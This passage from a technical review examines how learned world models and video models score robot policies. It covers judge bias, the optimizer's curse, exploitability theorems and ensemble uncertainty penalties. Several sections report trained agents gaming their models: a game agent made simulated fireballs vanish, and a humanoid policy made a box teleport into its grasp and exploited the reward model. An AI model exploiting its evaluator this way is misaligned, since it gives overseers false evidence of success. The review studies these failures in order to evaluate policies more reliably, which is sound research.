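The judge that labels generated videos as successes or failures adds its own bias to that of the videos. If it labels every success correctly but mistakes 10% of failures for successes, it adds 9 percentage points to the score of a policy that succeeds in 10% of the videos, but only 1 point to the score of one that succeeds in 90%. Weak policies gain more because more of their videos show failures.

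In RoboWorld, Jeon and Ye show three videos in which the scene hardly changes, but the vision-language judge gives scores of 5, 5 and 4 on a scale where 5 means success. Such errors could raise the score of a policy that does nothing useful. Using two judges can expose some of them. In WorldFailBench, Zhang and colleagues had two vision-language models label every video and an expert decide the roughly 10% of cases where the models disagreed. In a random sample of videos on which the models agreed, 97% of their labels matched human judgments.

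### DreamTrue's replay test

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, compared robot policies' success rates as estimated by two video models with their success rates in the RoboTwin physics simulator. They ran four policies in the simulator on three two-armed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block from one hand to the other and placing a pair of shoes. Each policy faced ten scenes per task with standard surface textures and ten with random ones, totaling 240 episodes. The simulator recorded each episode's outcome and full action sequence.

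Each video model then received the first image of an episode and the recorded actions, and generated the rest of the video. People, rather than an automatic judge, assessed the videos without knowing which model or policy had produced them. Because the actions were replayed rather than chosen in a closed-loop rollout, this tested only how well each model predicts the outcomes of given actions.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
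|---|---|---|
| Real failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Real successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average bias in success rate | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |
| Mean absolute error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Rank correlation | 0.850 | 0.937 |

The last three rows compare 24 combinations of policy, task and texture, with ten episodes in each. Ctrl-World overestimated success most for the weak combinations, often because it showed a failed grasp as a completed task. The best-fit line for its scores is 0.919 times the true success rate plus 0.087, so a policy that always fails would score about 9 percentage points too high, and one that always succeeds would score less than 1 point too high. DreamTrue's line, 1.032 times the true rate minus 0.009, is close to perfect agreement.

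DreamTrue's bias is small partly because its errors cancel. It got 23 of the 240 outcomes wrong, but 12 of these errors raised the score and 11 lowered it. Fewer errors cancel in the mean absolute error, which compares each combination separately. It is 7.08 points, or about 0.7 episodes in every ten.

DreamTrue's training includes a stage meant to prevent false successes. Li and colleagues changed the final position of the robot's hand in recorded action sequences, which can turn a good grasp into a miss, and had the video model generate videos of the altered actions. No real videos of these actions exist, so they trained a vision-language model on human labels to detect visible defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the video model for producing videos with fewer defects. In a separate test with 160 altered action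 sequences, this stage reduced the share of videos with implausible contact from 48% to 6%.

Comparing DreamTrue with Ctrl-World doesn't show whether this extra training stage lowered the error in success rates, because the two models also differ in their video generator, the way they receive actions and their training data. DreamTrue learned from other RoboTwin episodes, which may have made the test easier for it. Li and colleagues report the effect of the extra stage on visible defects but not on success rates, and the defect detector can't detect when a plausible outcome is wrong.

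### When bias affects the ranking

A bias that adds the same amount to every policy's score leaves the ranking intact. Success rates rarely have such a uniform bias, because a policy that always succeeds can't be overrated and one that always fails can't be underrated. Let f be the share of real failures that end up scored as successes, whether the video model or the judge is responsible, and m the share of real successes scored as failures. The earlier formula for a judge's errors then becomes

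score = f + (1 − f − m)V

If f and m are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, the policies are still ranked correctly, but every gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − m. With f = 0.4 and m = 0, policies with true success rates of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 score 0.97, 0.88 and 0.70. The worst policy gains 20 points and the best gains 2. The gap between the best two shrinks from 15 points to 9, so a team needs more rollouts to be sure which is better. A team that requires a success rate of 0.85 would also accept the second policy, whose true rate is 0.80.

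This bias is especially dangerous when failures cause harm. With m = 0, the apparent failure rate is 1 − f times the real one, so at f = 0.4 a policy that breaks something in 10% of episodes appears to do so in 6%. The value of f also probably differs between kinds of failure. Suppose policy A drops the object in 10% of episodes, and the model shows 80% of these drops correctly. Policy B crushes the object in 20% of episodes, but the training data contain almost no crushed objects, and the model shows only 20% of these failures. The apparent failure rates are 8% for A and 4% for B, so the team would choose B, which fails twice as often and does more damage. A similar error occurred in the first version of WorldGym, which scored a policy with noisy actions above the ordinary version.

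WorldFailBench provides evidence that current models often rank policies in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues used closed-loop rollouts to compare the success rates of five policies in seven video models with their success rates in the RoboTwin simulator. Averaged over tasks, the correlations between video model and simulator ranged from −0.31 to 0.60, while repeating the simulator runs gave 0.94. All seven models had learned from the same expert data for this test. The results fit the explanation that models trained mostly on successes are poor at predicting failures, but the experiment didn't compare different training data.

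The same benchmark shows how smaller predicted gaps can hide the conditions in which a policy becomes unreliable. In one case, a policy that picks up a bottle succeeded in every simulator run when the bottle was turned by 60 degrees and in none when it was turned by 80. Only two of the seven models predicted any drop, and both put it at 20 points. Four predicted that the policy would do better at 80 degrees. Across all the tested changes in orientation, the best model correctly predicted whether success would rise or fall 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of scenes with a large difference in success, so errors on ordinary scene changes may be smaller, but a team that tests a policy for safety is looking for these sudden drops.

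## What happens when policies are chosen or trained by their score in the model?

A team can use a world model to score one policy chosen in advance, to score many policies and keep the best, or to train a policy to maximise its score. With one fixed policy, the score includes the model's error about that policy. Keeping the best of many favours policies that the model overrates. Training strengthens this bias because it searches for high-scoring behaviour, whether the score comes from real skill or from errors in the model.

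### Picking the best of many

Suppose a team has 20 policies, each with a true success rate of 0.50. The world model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy chosen in advance will score 0.50 on average. But the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top policy will score about 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.1 = 0.69 on average, even though it is no better than the others.

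*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions. The overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten, so each added option raises it by less. If a team scored 1,000 equally good policy checkpoints over a long project, the top score would average about 0.82.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect never runs the other way on average. Let "top" be the policy with the highest score and "best" the policy with the highest true value. Then

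score(top) − V(top) ≥ score(top) − V(best) ≥ score(best) − V(best)

The first step holds because no policy has a higher true value than the best one, and the second holds because no policy has a higher score than the top-scoring one. If the scores are unbiased, the last difference is zero on average, so the first difference is at least zero on average.

More rollouts only partly help. With 50 rollouts per policy, sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 0.07, which raises the expected top score from 0.69 to 0.73. If the team runs the winner again with 50 fresh rollouts, its score falls to about 0.65 on average. It stays above 0.50 because the model makes the same error about that policy again.

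Differences between the policies' true success rates reduce the overestimate. Suppose three policies have true success rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the model's errors again have a standard deviation of 0.1. The top scorer is the best policy 73% of the time, and its score is 0.054 too high on average. With true rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the top scorer is the best policy 98% of the time, and the overestimate is 0.007. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had understated the 0.054 overestimate by more than half.

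Shared errors also make the effect smaller. If three quarters of the variance in the model's errors is common to all 20 policies, the rest of the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the expected top score is 0.59.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling every score towards a prior guess. If the team believes that true success rates vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the model's errors have the same standard deviation, it should move each score halfway to 0.5. A top score of 0.69 then becomes about 0.60. This removes the overestimate on average if the assumed spreads are right, but Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get them. In the example of 20 equal policies, the right correction would move the top score all the way to 0.50.

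### A test of all three degrees of pressure

In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested scoring a fixed set of policies, selecting policies by their score in the model, and training policies on that score. They used two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking robot, each with 45 policies taken from five checkpoints in each of nine training runs. They fitted an ensemble of five dynamics networks to 500,000 transitions, then ran each policy 128 times in the model and 50 times in the simulator that served as reality, with a horizon of 500 steps.

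The model ranked the fixed policies well, putting about 98% of pairs in the right order for the cheetah and 90% for the walker (Kendall's τ of 0.96 and 0.80). This was partly because policies shared some of their errors, which cancel when two policies are compared. For two checkpoints from the same walker run, the error in the difference between their scores was only about 11% of the most their separate errors could have produced. On the cheetah task it was 67%, so closely related policies don't always share most of their errors.

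To test selection, Ariq and Ahmad drew 200 random pools of each size from the 45 policies and picked the policy with the highest model score in each. On the cheetah task, the choices were almost perfect at every pool size. On the walker task, the normalised regret rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. A larger pool usually contains better policies, but also more chances to pick an overrated one. The pools overlapped heavily, so a few overrated policies could explain the rise.

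Training in the model did the most damage. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps inside the model, which they kept fixed. The policies' real returns fell by an average of 22 points on the cheetah task and 29 on the walker task, or about 30% and 19% of the range between the worst and best of the 45 policies. Their predicted returns did not rise on average, so a team that watches only for suspiciously high scores could miss the damage.

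### Model exploitation before video models

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in a model because of the model's errors but does worse in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) traces the idea through several fields. In the 1990s, engineers who evolved robot controllers in hand-written simulators found that the controllers relied on differences between the simulator and the real robot. In 2015, Nan Jiang and others showed that a planner using a model learned from little data should use a shorter effective horizon, because a long one leads it to spurious shortcuts. The phrase "model exploitation" became common only after David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) and Janner and colleagues' 2019 paper on short rollouts.

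Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. They trained the model on 10,000 episodes of random play and scored the agent by the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

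To remedy this, they made the model more random by raising a setting called the temperature. The table shows the average scores of agents they trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that acts at random scores about 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, which would raise any policy's score. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the agent had to find the movements that made them vanish. Randomness in the model's predictions made those movements less reliable, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn.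 Many later methods instead lower the reward where the model is uncertain.

### Why some policies always come out in the wrong order

Bhamidipaty and colleagues define exploitability by the order of policies, not by the size of the model's errors. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

V(π) > V(π′) but V_model(π′) > V_model(π)

This can hold without anyone training a policy in the model. The first version of WorldGym met the definition when it gave OpenVLA with a little added noise a higher score than ordinary OpenVLA.

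Their main theorem concerns sets that contain some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ very slightly from that policy's. On such a set, any model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. A model therefore can't give equal values to some policies that differ in real value and still rank the rest correctly.

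The proof compares the directions in which a small change to the policy raises its value. Suppose a robot approaches a cup slowly with probability x and squeezes it firmly with probability y. Near the current policy, the true value rises by 0.3 per unit of x and 0.1 per unit of y. In the model, it rises by 0.3 per unit of x and 0.2 per unit of y. The model is right that both habits help, but it overrates the firm squeeze. If the team raises x by 0.01 and lowers y by 0.02, then

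- the true value changes by 0.3 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.02 = +0.001
- the value in the model changes by 0.3 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.02 = −0.001

The model therefore ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. Such a trade exists wherever the directions of steepest improvement in the model and in reality differ, so avoiding it requires the directions to agree throughout the set. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that all policies then have the same ranking in the model as in reality, including those outside the set. Agreement in a small region extends to the whole space because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities.

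The theorem still applies if the set is restricted to good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best value, or to policies that are almost deterministic. But it gives no minimum size for the reversal. In the example, the reversal lowers the value by 0.001, too little for a robotics team to notice.

A team that compares 20 checkpoints has a finite set of policies, so the theorem doesn't show that its model must reverse the order of any pair. But a finite set doesn't rule out reversals. For reward functions, an earlier theorem guarantees that, under mild conditions, every finite set of policies has an imperfect reward that reverses no pair and still gives some policies different scores. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same conditions don't guarantee an imperfect dynamics model with these properties.

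Their counterexample is a task with two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward in both states, one only in the first, and one in neither. Every dynamics model ranks these three correctly, so the differently ranking model that the guarantee describes doesn't exist. The result means that nobody has a general condition for telling in advance which finite sets of policies are safe from misranking, but it doesn't mean that models usually misrank them.

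### The safe horizon

Small reversals rarely matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when a model can rule out large ones. Let g be the tolerated reversal. A model fails this weaker test only if one policy is better by more than g in reality while the other is better by more than g in the model. Let δ again be the model's largest total variation error in any one step, with exact rewards between 0 and 1. The longest effective horizon at which the model is sure to pass is

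H = ( 1 + g + √( (1 − g)² + 4g/δ ) ) / 2

With g = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. This corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

The formula follows from the tight version of the simulation lemma:

1. For an effective horizon h, the lemma limits the error in any policy's value to B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).
2. To reverse two policies by more than g in each world, the model's errors about them must add up to more than 2g. At least one error must then exceed g.
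3. If B is at most g, this can't happen. At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which is exactly the tolerated reversal.

Any longer horizon can be unsafe. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step in which it holds a cup. In reality, a firm grip never fails and a loose grip fails with probability 0.01 per step, but in the model these probabilities are swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, the firm grip is worth 11 in reality and the loose grip is worth 10, and the model swaps these values too. At any longer horizon, the two values differ by more than 1 in both cases.

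At an effective horizon of 11, the highest possible value is 11, so a reversal of 1 is about 9% of the scale. To rule out reversals of 9% at an effective horizon of 100, δ would have to be about 0.001, ten times smaller. The same reasoning applies to tasks judged only as a success or failure at the end. With δ = 0.01, reversals of more than 10 percentage points in the success rate are ruled out only for tasks of up to 10 steps.

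The theorems assume finitely many states and actions and a policy that observes the full state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous movements and incomplete observations, both common in robotics, to future work. The formula also depends on δ, which is hard to measure. If one wrong pixel makes δ equal to 1, the safe horizon for g = 1 is only two steps.

The formula also assumes the worst case, in which every error favours the wrong policy, whereas Ariq and Ahmad's models kept most pairs of policies in the correct order over 500 steps. Beyond the safe horizon, the ranking is no longer guaranteed but may still be correct.

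### A box that teleports into the robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, saw model exploitation in a video world model with 1.4 billion parameters. The task was for a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. They first trained the world model on 16.5 hours of varied, unstructured robot activity, and trained a reward model to recognise frames that looked like a demonstration of the task. The policy then learned from scratch inside the world model, without imitating demonstrations.

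The policy found at least two ways to get a high reward without grasping the box. In one, it moved its hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The first may have worked because a hand in a lifting pose usually held a box in the training video, so the model filled in the missing box.

To repair the model, Amigo and colleagues ran the cheating policies on the real robot, where the box stayed on the table, and recorded what happened. After each round, they fine-tuned the original dynamics model on all the data collected so far and attached a new reward model. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of video, about a fifth of the final 20.9 hours. In the examples they show, the repaired model no longer moves the box without a proper grasp.

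As with DAgger, the new data cover the situations that the policy had learned to seek out, which a random sample of robot activity might never contain. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found with PlayWorld that varied data helped less when the data didn't match what policies do.

The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated demonstrations. Ten trials each are too few to show which policy is better. Amigo and colleagues don't report how often a policy from the unrepaired model succeeded on the real robot, so the benefit of the repair is unknown. They needed seven rounds, which suggests that fixing one error left others that the next policy could exploit.

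Objects in video models often move without contact, even when no policy has been chosen or trained to exploit this error. *WorldSimProbe*, a benchmark that *PrimeSim* (2026) uses to compare six video models, tests whether objects stay still when the robot doesn't touch them. PrimeSim's own model scored 85.7, Ctrl-World scored 77.5, and the other four scored between 57.8 and 68.2.

### When refreshing the model helps

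Several other systems update the world model as the policy changes. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tunes Ctrl-World on successful and failed real rollouts of the current policy, adding new rollouts in each round. World-VLA-Loop, described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, does something similar because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits.

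*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests such a method on LIBERO. The researchers trained a video model on 1,500 episodes from the original policy, trained the policy inside it, then refined the model with 1,000 episodes from the improved policy. The policy's average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that trained a policy in a fixed world model reached 50.9% with the same number of real episodes. *WoVR* also used a better video model and started some rollouts close to the critical moments of a task, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from refreshing the model. Still, both results show that training in an imperfect model can improve a policy despite the exploitability theorem.

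Fine-tuning on new data can also make a model worse for training policies, even when it improves the model's predictions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied a published dynamics model of a four-legged robot. Policies trained in the released model could walk in a separate physics simulator. Singh then fine-tuned 18 copies of the model on data from that simulator. All 18 predicted the simulator's behaviour better than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. As few as 20 fine-tuning steps could cause this.

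The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh built the physics simulator by hand. Still, its results mean that lower prediction error is not enough evidence that a repair has worked. A team also needs to train a policy in the repaired model and run that policy outside it.

### Grading a policy outside the model that trained it

The review *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that one learned model can now host both a policy's training and the audit of the result. This is convenient, but the audit is weak evidence. If training raises a policy's score from 0.50 to 0.90, then

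rise in score = rise in true success rate + rise in the model's error

This score could come from a true success rate of 0.90, or from a true rate of 0.40 and a model that shows boxes flying into the hand. Running more rollouts in the same model can't show which is the case. A policy that learned only from real demonstrations may also have a biased score, but its training can't have taught it to exploit the model's errors.

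A second world model scores the winning policy more accurately only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. In the example with 20 equal policies, suppose the second model's errors are the same size as the first's and have a correlation of 0.8 with them. The winner would then score about 0.65 in the second model, against 0.69 in the first. Its expected score would fall to the true 0.50 only if the two models' errors were uncorrelated.

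Two models trained on separate halves of the same data can still share most of their errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) demonstrate this danger for one-off decisions, rather than robot rollouts, in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The standard model-based evaluation still gave estimated employment gains of about 60%.

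They also prove that using separate models to choose and grade a policy doesn't solve the problem in general, even if both models are accurate on held-out data. Mannor and colleagues pointed out that splitting the data doesn't remove the error from a wrong functional form, and Bastani and colleagues show that it doesn't remove the bias of models that pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. For example, two video models trained on different halves of a set of demonstrations would both have seen few dropped cups.

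The success judge that grades the final policy also needs to be separate from the one that supplied the training reward. Amigo and colleagues found policies that exploited the reward model as well as the world model. If such a policy is graded by the same judge it was trained on, its false successes will be counted as successes again.

For these reasons, the final evaluation of a policy trained in a world model has to come from outside that model, preferably from real trials. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, similarly proposes judging learned training environments by whether they preserve policy rankings, improve real performance and avoid errors that a policy can exploit. The rule is less strict for teams that only select policies. They can use the model to narrow 20 candidates to three, for example, but they should report the winner's success rate from new real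 trials, not the score used to select it.

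## Can a model show where it should not be trusted?

A team that relies on a world model's scores needs to know which of them are doubtful. A model can be uncertain because the world is random, as when a cup slips from the same grip half the time, or because it has too little relevant data, as when no logged robot ever held that kind of cup. Statisticians call the first aleatoric and the second epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces only the second.

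A single network may predict a 50% chance of a slip whether it was trained on many similar situations or only a few. An ensemble can distinguish these cases by using several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different random samples of the data. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful but tend to differ where data are thin, because there the predictions depend on these random differences in training.

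Suppose five networks predict the probability that a grip holds. For a familiar cup that often slips, all five predict 0.5. For an unfamiliar cup, they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average p̄ is 0.5 both times, but the variance of the outcome splits differently:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The sum is 0.25 + 0 for the familiar cup and 0.17 + 0.08 for the unfamiliar one. The second term is the ensemble's disagreement, which estimates the uncertainty caused by limited data. If a team runs the same policy in each network separately, the disagreement becomes a spread of estimated policy values.

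### MOPO: a penalty that gives a lower bound

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used uncertainty to stop policies from exploiting a model's errors. Their method trains a policy from a fixed log, using the short model rollouts of MBPO, but it replaces the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates how wrong the model is in that situation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the model's real error, the penalised value of any policy is at most its true value. With known rewards between 0 and 1, the proof has three steps:

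1. The error V_model − V is the sum over steps of γᵗ⁺¹ times the average of E_model[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)]. The average is over the states and actions that the policy meets in the model.
2. As in the proof of the simulation lemma, each difference is at most u/(1−γ) if u is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states.
3. With λ = γ/(1−γ), the penalties add up to at least the whole error. Subtracting them from V_model therefore gives a number no higher than V.

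At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 at every step produces a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost as large as the highest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state, though they acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. The standard deviation measures how much noise each network predicts in the outcome, so u can be small even where the networks predict very different next states.

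The method still worked well for training. It beat MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle to the direction in its data. Its average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. The best logged episode had earned 2,312.

### MOReL: ending the rollout where networks disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time, uses a stricter method. It trains four networks and measures disagreement as the largest distance between any two of their predictions for the next state. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives the lowest reward at every step. This gives a policy trained in the altered model a strong incentive to avoid unfamiliar situations.

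The guarantee for MOReL limits the error in both directions. A policy's value in the altered model can exceed its true value only slightly, because of small remaining errors in the familiar situations. It can fall much further below. For rewards between −1 and 1, the additional shortfall is at most

2/(1−γ) · E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unfamiliar situation in the real environment. At γ = 0.99, true values range from −100 to 100. The limit is about 181 if T is 10, 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. The altered model is therefore informative about policies that stay close to the data, and close to useless for those that leave early.

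MOReL gave the best result in 12 of 20 comparisons with methods that use no dynamics model. During training, the policies' values in the altered model closely followed their real returns and never exceeded them by much. Kidambi and colleagues conclude that the altered model is a good substitute for the real environment when evaluating policies. But these policies were trained in the altered model, so they had learned to avoid HALT. A policy trained elsewhere may reach HALT within a few steps. If a robot opens drawers by hooking the edge, and the log contains only drawers opened by their handles, every rollout could end in HALT whether or not hooking works.

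### When all the networks make the same mistake

Disagreement can reveal only the errors on which the networks differ. If every grip in the training data held, all five networks may predict that a weak grip holds too. The disagreement and any penalty based on it are then close to zero, so a policy can exploit the error.

Networks with the same design also share the errors it causes. In the earlier example of wet and dry cups, every network that receives only the current image would make the same underestimate, and more data would bring their predictions closer to that same wrong value.

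An ensemble can also improve predictions without improving decisions. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), which argues that model uncertainty is a poor signal of risk, tested planners that steer a simulated robot around 12 obstacles. An ensemble of three networks predicted more accurately than a single plain network, but its planner earned less reward. With the ensemble, the robot hit something in 38% of episodes, compared with 12% with a recurrent model.

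### The edge-of-reach problem

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) questions why uncertainty penalties help in training at all. The researchers replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and left everything else the same. This removes model error, so every penalty becomes zero and the policies should improve. The table shows scores for three D4RL datasets collected by partly trained policies, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The first two columns of scores are for MOBILE, a leading penalty method.

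| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Short rollouts cause this problem. These methods update the value of one state using the estimated value of the next. Some states can appear only at the end of a rollout, so their values are used to update other states but are never updated themselves. If one of these values is too high, nothing corrects it, and the policy learns to head for that state. In a toy problem, Sims and colleagues restored normal learning by supplying correct values at only 0.4% of the states.

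Sims and colleagues argue that the edge-of-reach problem, not model error, explains most of the trouble on D4RL. Without a penalty, the estimated values grew enormously, although the rewards in the model stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. Uncertainty penalties help by accident, because states at the edge of reach also tend to be far from the data, where the networks are uncertain. Their method, RAVL, instead trains an ensemble of Q functions and uses the lowest estimate.

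An evaluator that runs whole episodes and adds up the rewards has no such states, so it avoids this problem. But the good training results of methods such as MOPO can't be taken as evidence that their penalties find a model's errors. Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for the main D4RL tasks are very accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

### Why a penalised score can rank policies wrongly

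Even a valid penalty can mislead an evaluator. Consider a 50-step task judged only as a success or failure at the end, with γ = 1 and λ = 1. Suppose the model happens to predict the success rates of policies A and B correctly, and u averages 0.001 per step for A and 0.005 for B, which behaves less like the logged data. Over 50 steps, the penalties lower A's estimated success rate by 0.05 and B's by 0.25, although both predictions were correct.

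| Policy | True success rate | Penalty | Penalised score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.95 |

Both penalised scores are correct lower bounds, but they put the worse policy first.

In training, this is a reasonable trade-off for safety. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest penalised score is worth at least V − 2 × penalty for every policy in the comparison, which here guarantees a value of at least 0.50. By choosing policy A, which is worth 0.60, the team avoids the risk that B is worth only 0.45.

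An evaluator has to report which policy is better, and uncertainty about B means that B could be better or worse than predicted. The proof limits the error in both directions, so the team can add the penalty as well as subtract it. The resulting intervals overlap, so the team should report that it can't tell from the model which policy is better. Ranking by penalised score instead would systematically favour policies that resemble the ones the team already has.

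### Comparing policies with the option to abstain

Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, tested how well ensembles support answers that come with a confidence level. Each question in their benchmark is which of two policies will earn more reward, given their starting states and a horizon. They trained 100 dynamics networks on each D4RL dataset and ran both policies in every network. They took the majority vote as the answer and the size of the majority as the confidence. An evaluator can then refuse to answer when the confidence is below a threshold.

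They had removed questions where the true returns differed by less than 10. If the ensemble answered every remaining question, it made the following share of errors, where guessing would give 50%:

| Horizon | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 19% | 5% | 3% |
| 30 steps | 38% | 28% | 13% |
| 50 steps | 43% | 33% | 26% |

To measure the benefit of abstaining, Koul and colleagues raise the threshold step by step and plot the error rate among the questions still answered. The area under this curve is the average error rate over all levels of abstention. If the confidence were random, the area would equal the error rate with no abstention. It was lower in all three environments, so the votes helped identify which answers were wrong. The area was 0.22 for HalfCheetah, compared with an error rate of 0.37 without abstention, 0.14 compared with 0.27 for Hopper, and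 0.07 compared with 0.16 for Walker2d.

But in most cases, at least half of the questions were still answered at every threshold, apparently because all the networks gave the same answer to them. The large area for HalfCheetah suggests that many of these unanimous answers were wrong. Increasing the number of networks from 10 to 100 hardly changed the area, as we would expect if the networks make the same errors. Autoregressive networks, which had the best median ranking in DOPE's tests with good coverage, gave no clear improvement either.

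Koul and colleagues also tried a confidence interval for the average difference between the two policies' values. This reduced the area on HalfCheetah and Hopper but increased it on Walker2d. Such an interval is easy to misread. If the 100 differences average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.02 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. That seems to show that one policy is better, although about 40 of the 100 networks rank the other policy higher. Adding networks narrows the interval further, even if they all share an error. For evaluation, the spread of the individual estimates is a better measure of uncertainty, though it also leaves out shared errors.

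*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calculates a confidence interval directly from the log, without a dynamics model or knowledge of the behaviour policies. It proves that the interval is valid both for finite samples and in the limit of infinite data. Koul and colleagues considered methods of this type too slow for their purpose, because each new policy requires another optimisation.

### RWM-U: ensemble uncertainty on real robots

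RWM-U, a 2025 dynamics model for robots, uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty over much longer rollouts than MOPO did. It predicts joint positions, velocities and similar readings, not images. One recurrent network summarises the last 32 steps, and five small output networks each predict the next step. Their disagreement sets the penalty at every step. Both this disagreement and the real error can grow over a rollout of up to 100 steps.

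Its developers trained walking policies for a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, and a humanoid, Unitree G1, entirely from fixed datasets. The results depended heavily on the penalty weight, λ. At λ = 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but collided or failed to walk in reality. At 2.0 or above, they stood still or barely moved. At 1.0, both robots walked well. The developers could not have found the best weight by comparing rewards in the model, because the weakest penalties produced the highest rewards there.

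On the real ANYmal, a policy trained on 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real transitions scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the policy that had collected the data. When 600,000 of the million transitions were real, the score fell to 0.59. The developers explain that the real data contained few risky movements or failures, and the uncertainty penalty could not make up for their scarcity.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested disagreement as a measure of uncertainty on ten episodes. Disagreement was smaller than the actual error both one step and 100 steps ahead, so the model was overconfident. The episodes overlapped with the model's training data, so the overconfidence could be worse on new data. Disagreement did help show which predictions were less accurate. After 100 steps, it ranked errors better than counting how many steps the model had predicted. Over whole 400-step trajectories,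 however, it was not clearly better than the size of the predicted movement.

A training method can tolerate disagreement that is too small, because tuning λ corrects the scale. An evaluator can't simply do the same. If disagreement is three times too small, an interval of 0.55 to 0.65 should run from 0.45 to 0.75, but the team can't learn that factor from the ensemble alone. Part of the overconfidence may come from the recurrent network that all five outputs share. In a small test on four samples outside the training data, an ensemble with no shared part was better calibrated.

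### Cheaper checks for video models

RWM-U takes about an hour to train on one GPU, so training five complete copies would be practical. Video world models are far larger, and *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes ensembles of them as generally impractical. Five models of 5 billion parameters each would need five times the compute of one, both for training and for every rollout. If all five started from the same pretrained video model, they could also share many of its errors.

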